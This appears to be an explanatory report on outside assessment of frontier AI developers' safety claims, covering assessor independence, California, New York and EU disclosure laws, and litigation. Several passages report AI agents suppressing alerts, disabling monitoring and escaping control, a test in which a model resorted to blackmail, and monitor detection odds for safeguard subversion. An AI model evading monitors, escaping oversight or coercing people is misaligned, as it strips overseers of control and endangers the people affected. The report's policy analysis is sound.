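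METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to information on how test results influence release decisions.

Apollo has the most detailed assignment. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model had tried to subvert its safeguards three times. If OpenAI's monitors had a 90% chance of catching each attempt, they would miss all three about once in 1,000 cases. If the chance were 50%, they would miss all three once in eight. Apollo is right to assess both claims, because a clean record is less reassuring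 when the monitoring is weaker.

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

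OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also seems to have broadened its view of what assessors are for. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. In November 2026, the company wanted assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

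Thezvi thinks the four assessors are good choices but finds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The programme looks respectable when judged against the accord but plainly doesn't fulfil the pledge, although OpenAI could still build on the programme.

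### How independent the assessors are

An assessor can be independent in some ways and dependent in others, so "independent assessment" covers very different arrangements.

METR relies on donations from individuals and foundations and on public institutions such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

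Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but in the long term would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from governments. Direct payment doesn't break the conditions in the researchers' letter if it isn't tied to the findings, but Accenture would not want to lose a client of this size. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will help debug models as well as assess them, so it may end up judging its own repairs, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

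OpenAI and Anthropic choose their assessors and, to a large extent, the questions those assessors investigate. METR can decide what to look for within OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI limited it to that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic.) A finding that this run produced no serious misalignment would be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. At Anthropic, METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models, so it could report a broken commitment even if no model had misbehaved.

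A company can usually get rid of an awkward assessor without cancelling a contract. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last for months or weeks, so it can decline to renew them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Balesni feared in October that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR altogether. It didn't, but the agreement it signed in November was narrow.

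Assessors have gained more control over what they publish since the summer. Reuters reported that in the monitoring trial, METR and Redwood couldn't reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

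This last rule protects OpenAI from rumours, which an assessor shouldn't publish anyway, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of influence over how testimony reaches the public. If an employee says that a manager told the team to ignore an alert, the best evidence might be a Slack message. Apollo can't search for it, so the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. METR's mid-October proposal asked for private interviews with staff, who are more likely to take part if the company doesn't have to approve the conversation first.

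### Ties to the companies, and to effective altruism

Some critics doubt METR's independence because of ideological and personal ties rather than contracts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators, including people at METR, have drawn complaints for being too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Others object to personal ties with the companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

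METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community is small and people who have worked at a leading developer are well qualified to evaluate its models. Barnes once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

The two complaints are about opposite biases. Someone who has long believed that AI could be catastrophic may be too quick to see danger, while someone with a spouse or former colleagues at the company may be too slow. Neither background means that a particular finding is wrong. If readers could see the evidence, they could check the finding themselves and would have less reason to care who produced it. When a company redacts most of the evidence, as Anthropic did in November, readers have to rely on the assessor's reputation, so these possible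 biases matter much more.

Having several assessors with different backgrounds would help. The researchers ask for this in their letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun doing it. But assessors can check one another only if they look at the same thing. OpenAI gave its four assessors different questions and different access, so if Apollo misreads the training data, METR and Transluce may never see enough of it to notice.

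### Whether the science is good enough

Even independent assessors need methods that work. In July 2025, AISI criticised research on scheming, the subject closest to Apollo's assignment. Many of the studies relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and exaggerated what their results showed, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, agreed that the field was "in disarray". In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers had blocked a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, had said in June that it "felt important to educate people on what the risks look like". Researchers who run such tests argue that the tests show what a model can do in specific circumstances, even if they don't prove that it will misbehave in ordinary use.

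That defence works for a warning, but Apollo has been asked the harder question of whether models have behaved this way in OpenAI's actual work and would be caught if they did. Access to internal records should help, because an assessor can see what agents did outside staged tests. Controls are still needed, because an assessor who finds suspicious reasoning in 50 records has to find out how often the same method flags records of ordinary work.

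Existing methods may also be inadequate for investigating the larger incidents. After the Hugging Face inquiry, one investigator said publicly that there were no good approaches yet for understanding what many AI agents are doing, and why, when they work together.

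## What laws now require of safety claims

The assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work there because the companies invited them. California and the European Union (EU) already have laws that require developers to disclose how they assess risk, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. All three laws allow penalties for false information. They do much less to ensure that anyone checks a safety claim before the public relies on it.

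### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models and puts more duties on "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets a developer include these summaries in its system card, which then serves partly as a legal disclosure.

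The law leaves most of the content to the developer. IAPS points out that it sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none. Developers can also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify each redaction where they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

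California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* describes it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that harmed many teenagers in separate incidents would fall outside the definition.

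New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text as SB 53 on frameworks and internal use, according to IAPS.

The EU asks for more, but most of what companies report to it stays private. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as STREAM asks developers what would have changed their conclusion. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

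| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary |
| What a regulator gets | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | The full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
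| Who checks | No compulsory outside audit | No compulsory outside audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test models |
| Maximum penalty for false information | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2026. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

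### Who checks the claims

Under the EU's Code, a developer must test its model and have qualified outside evaluators test it too. It can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal, since there are so few qualified evaluators.

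California has so far regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" AI audit, which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

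AB 1405 has fairly strict rules on auditor independence, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises. Auditors can't evaluate their earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. The audit report must cover its limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

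These rules would stop a firm like Goodfire from auditing models it had helped debug, but only if the work counted as a covered audit. Much of what the assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic do may not count. Apollo, for example, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their safeguards, not whether OpenAI complies with Californian law.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to an analysis on Mondaq, this means a court may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. A company might then prefer a narrow audit that it is sure to pass.

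Illinois goes further than California or New York. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

### One misleading statement under each law

Larkfield's model report from an earlier section can show how these laws would work in practice. Larkfield wrote that Teal 2 scored 58% on a virology test and doesn't give meaningful help with biological weapons. It left out that a version without refusal training had scored 72%, and that its own rule was to add safeguards if any score exceeded the virologists' average of 61%. Suppose that this rule is in Larkfield's published framework, and that Larkfield released Teal 2 without adding safeguards.

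In California, the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The 58% is accurate, so the case would depend on what Larkfield omitted. Larkfield would reply that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a weapon, and that its staff honestly believed Teal 2 was safe. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but reasonableness would be hard for Larkfield to show because it had ignored its own rule.

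The attorney general might do better to argue that Larkfield broke its framework, which SB 53 also penalises, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. For any large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

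SB 53 also forbids smaller developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but its section on penalties applies only to large developers. A start-up that published Larkfield's statement could break the law without facing that fine.

New York's attorney general could make roughly the same case about a report published after the RAISE Act takes effect. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois might find the problem, but would have to compare the report with the raw test results to do so. An auditor who only checked that Larkfield had a framework and had published a report would miss it.

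The European Commission could fine Larkfield for supplying misleading information if it left the 72% out of its report to the AI Office. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If Larkfield gave the AI Office every result and misled only the public, that offence wouldn't apply, but the AI Office could still conclude that Larkfield hadn't reduced the risk enough.

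All of this assumes that somebody finds out about the missing score. The public report contains no sign of it, so an official who reads only that report would have no reason to ask for more. Someone who worked on the test is most likely to reveal it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill, and developers often hire outside experts for this kind of test.

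### Penalties for breaking rules that the company wrote

Larkfield was easy to accuse because its framework contained a number, but most real frameworks are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

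Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

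The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. They also often wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development.

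Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based their ideal framework largely on an earlier proposal that one of them had led. A different ideal would have given different scores. They graded what companies had written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. But the quotations are public, and "may consider" commits a company to nothing, whether or not one accepts the percentages.

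Vague commitments weaken SB 53, which punishes a developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law exposes a company that promises to stop at a stated test score to more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" measures, because the second company can defend nearly anything it does. Several frameworks had already become weaker or less specific in later versions. SB 53 now makes a developer publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so outsiders can at least see when a framework has been weakened.

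### Models that the public can't use yet

Companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the law keeps the summaries confidential.

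IAPS's April 2026 guidance covers harmful actions by the model itself and by employees who misuse or steal it. For each, the developer would present evidence on whether the model or employee is able to cause harm, whether either is inclined to, and whether the company's controls leave an opportunity.

The developer would write a new report within 14 days if a change or an incident undermined its previous argument, and at least every three months otherwise. It would put the details of its defences against employees in a confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them to get around those defences.

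The most useful rule is that a report should present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. IAPS notes that engineers in nuclear power and aviation already do this. The rule would also make omissions riskier. Larkfield could explain its missing 72% as summarising, but a required section on the best reasons to doubt its conclusion would itself be misleading if it left out the 72%.

A company could meet the rule with objections that are easy to answer, so the section would work better if someone who doubts the conclusion wrote it, as in OpenAI's proposed dissent reports. IAPS's safety standard is also rather lenient, because the developer has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already on the market. If those systems become more dangerous each year, the standard loosens with them, which is the ratcheting McCaslin and colleagues warn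 about.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first big test of a developer's safety statements in California relies mainly on older law. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his two claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. News reports on the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

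The suit challenges OpenAI's safety statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. These are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

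OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

A court can test a claim of "constant oversight" much more easily than a claim that "the risk is low". Logs and staff testimony can show whether anyone was watching the agents, but calling a risk low is partly a judgement, and an incident doesn't prove that the judgement was unreasonable. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' terms, the state has mostly targeted descriptive claims. Companies could respond by describing their safeguards less and asserting more general conclusions, which would leave readers worse off.

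The Unfair Competition Law also helps the state because it doesn't require a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and has no good-faith exemption like SB 53's. But the penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order forcing the company to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

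Other officials have used consumer law in the same way. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, warning that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices nationwide, confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

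### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom brought forward their deadlines. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and open the registry by December 2027. He also asked a group of experts whether California should go further, and published their recommendations on 18 November.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposal to make independent testing of AI models compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and outsiders would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.

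The experts also suggest that California consider assigning companies their auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". If the state chose the auditor, the auditor would be much less likely to lose its next job over a critical report. This is the best answer so far to Scholl's objection that companies shop for lenient auditors, although the state would have to choose well.

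Newsom had asked whether auditors should work on site at the largest developers. The recommendations that CalMatters lists don't include this, and neither does the summary in Random Lengths News. But auditors would probably need to spend a lot of time at a company to verify its work through every stage of training.

Several other recommendations would help officials discover misleading claims. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Companies would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The experts considered only catastrophic risk and left out harms such as discrimination or damage to children's mental health.

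The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, then the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models. He did not mention compulsory audits in the remarks CalMatters quoted.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a federal legal requirement for developers, rather than a voluntary promise like those in the White House Accord. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Abroad, nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Finland's foreign ministry says. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks medium-sized countries could join with California and use their combined markets to persuade the largest companies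 to follow the statement's guidelines.

### The case against mandates

One objection is that the science isn't ready. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws partly because national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Plenty of evidence supports this objection. METR got estimates ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 from one set of test runs, and tests with the same label often rank models differently. If a law had named a benchmark in 2024, companies might still be reporting scores on a test that every model now passes.

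This is a good argument against writing specific tests into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to publish their results, the version they tested and what would have changed their conclusion, because readers need those details most when the tests are unreliable. It applies partly to compulsory audits, since an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it describes but can't yet say with much confidence that a model is safe.

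Another objection is that companies will do only what the law lists. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they get an assessment only to comply with a law, and that assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan also fears empty testing, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Each may be right about different companies. A developer that already gives METR wide access could start to treat the legal minimum as enough, while one that gives outside assessors no access would have to do more than it does now.

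Laws against misleading statements may also make companies say less. A comment under the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the safest course for a company is not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, whether in interviews or on its website. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring certain disclosures and exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. But companies could probably have left out some of the most useful facts in their model reports. For example, a cautious lawyer might well have cut Anthropic's admission that its alignment audit failed to detect a deliberately misaligned model.

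Finally, the rules differ between jurisdictions. The Business Software Alliance warned that California's system would add to regulatory fragmentation, and OpenAI, which supported both auditing laws, wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements. California, for example, gives a company 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, while the EU's Code allows two to 15 days depending on severity.

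Companies spend time dealing with these differences, but they can usually satisfy all the rules by meeting the strictest. IAPS designed its reports on internal use to work under three legal systems, and SB 813 directs California's regulators to accept audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere if they cover the same issues. The rules would be much harder to reconcile if two states set different limits on acceptable risk, but so far neither California nor New York has set one.
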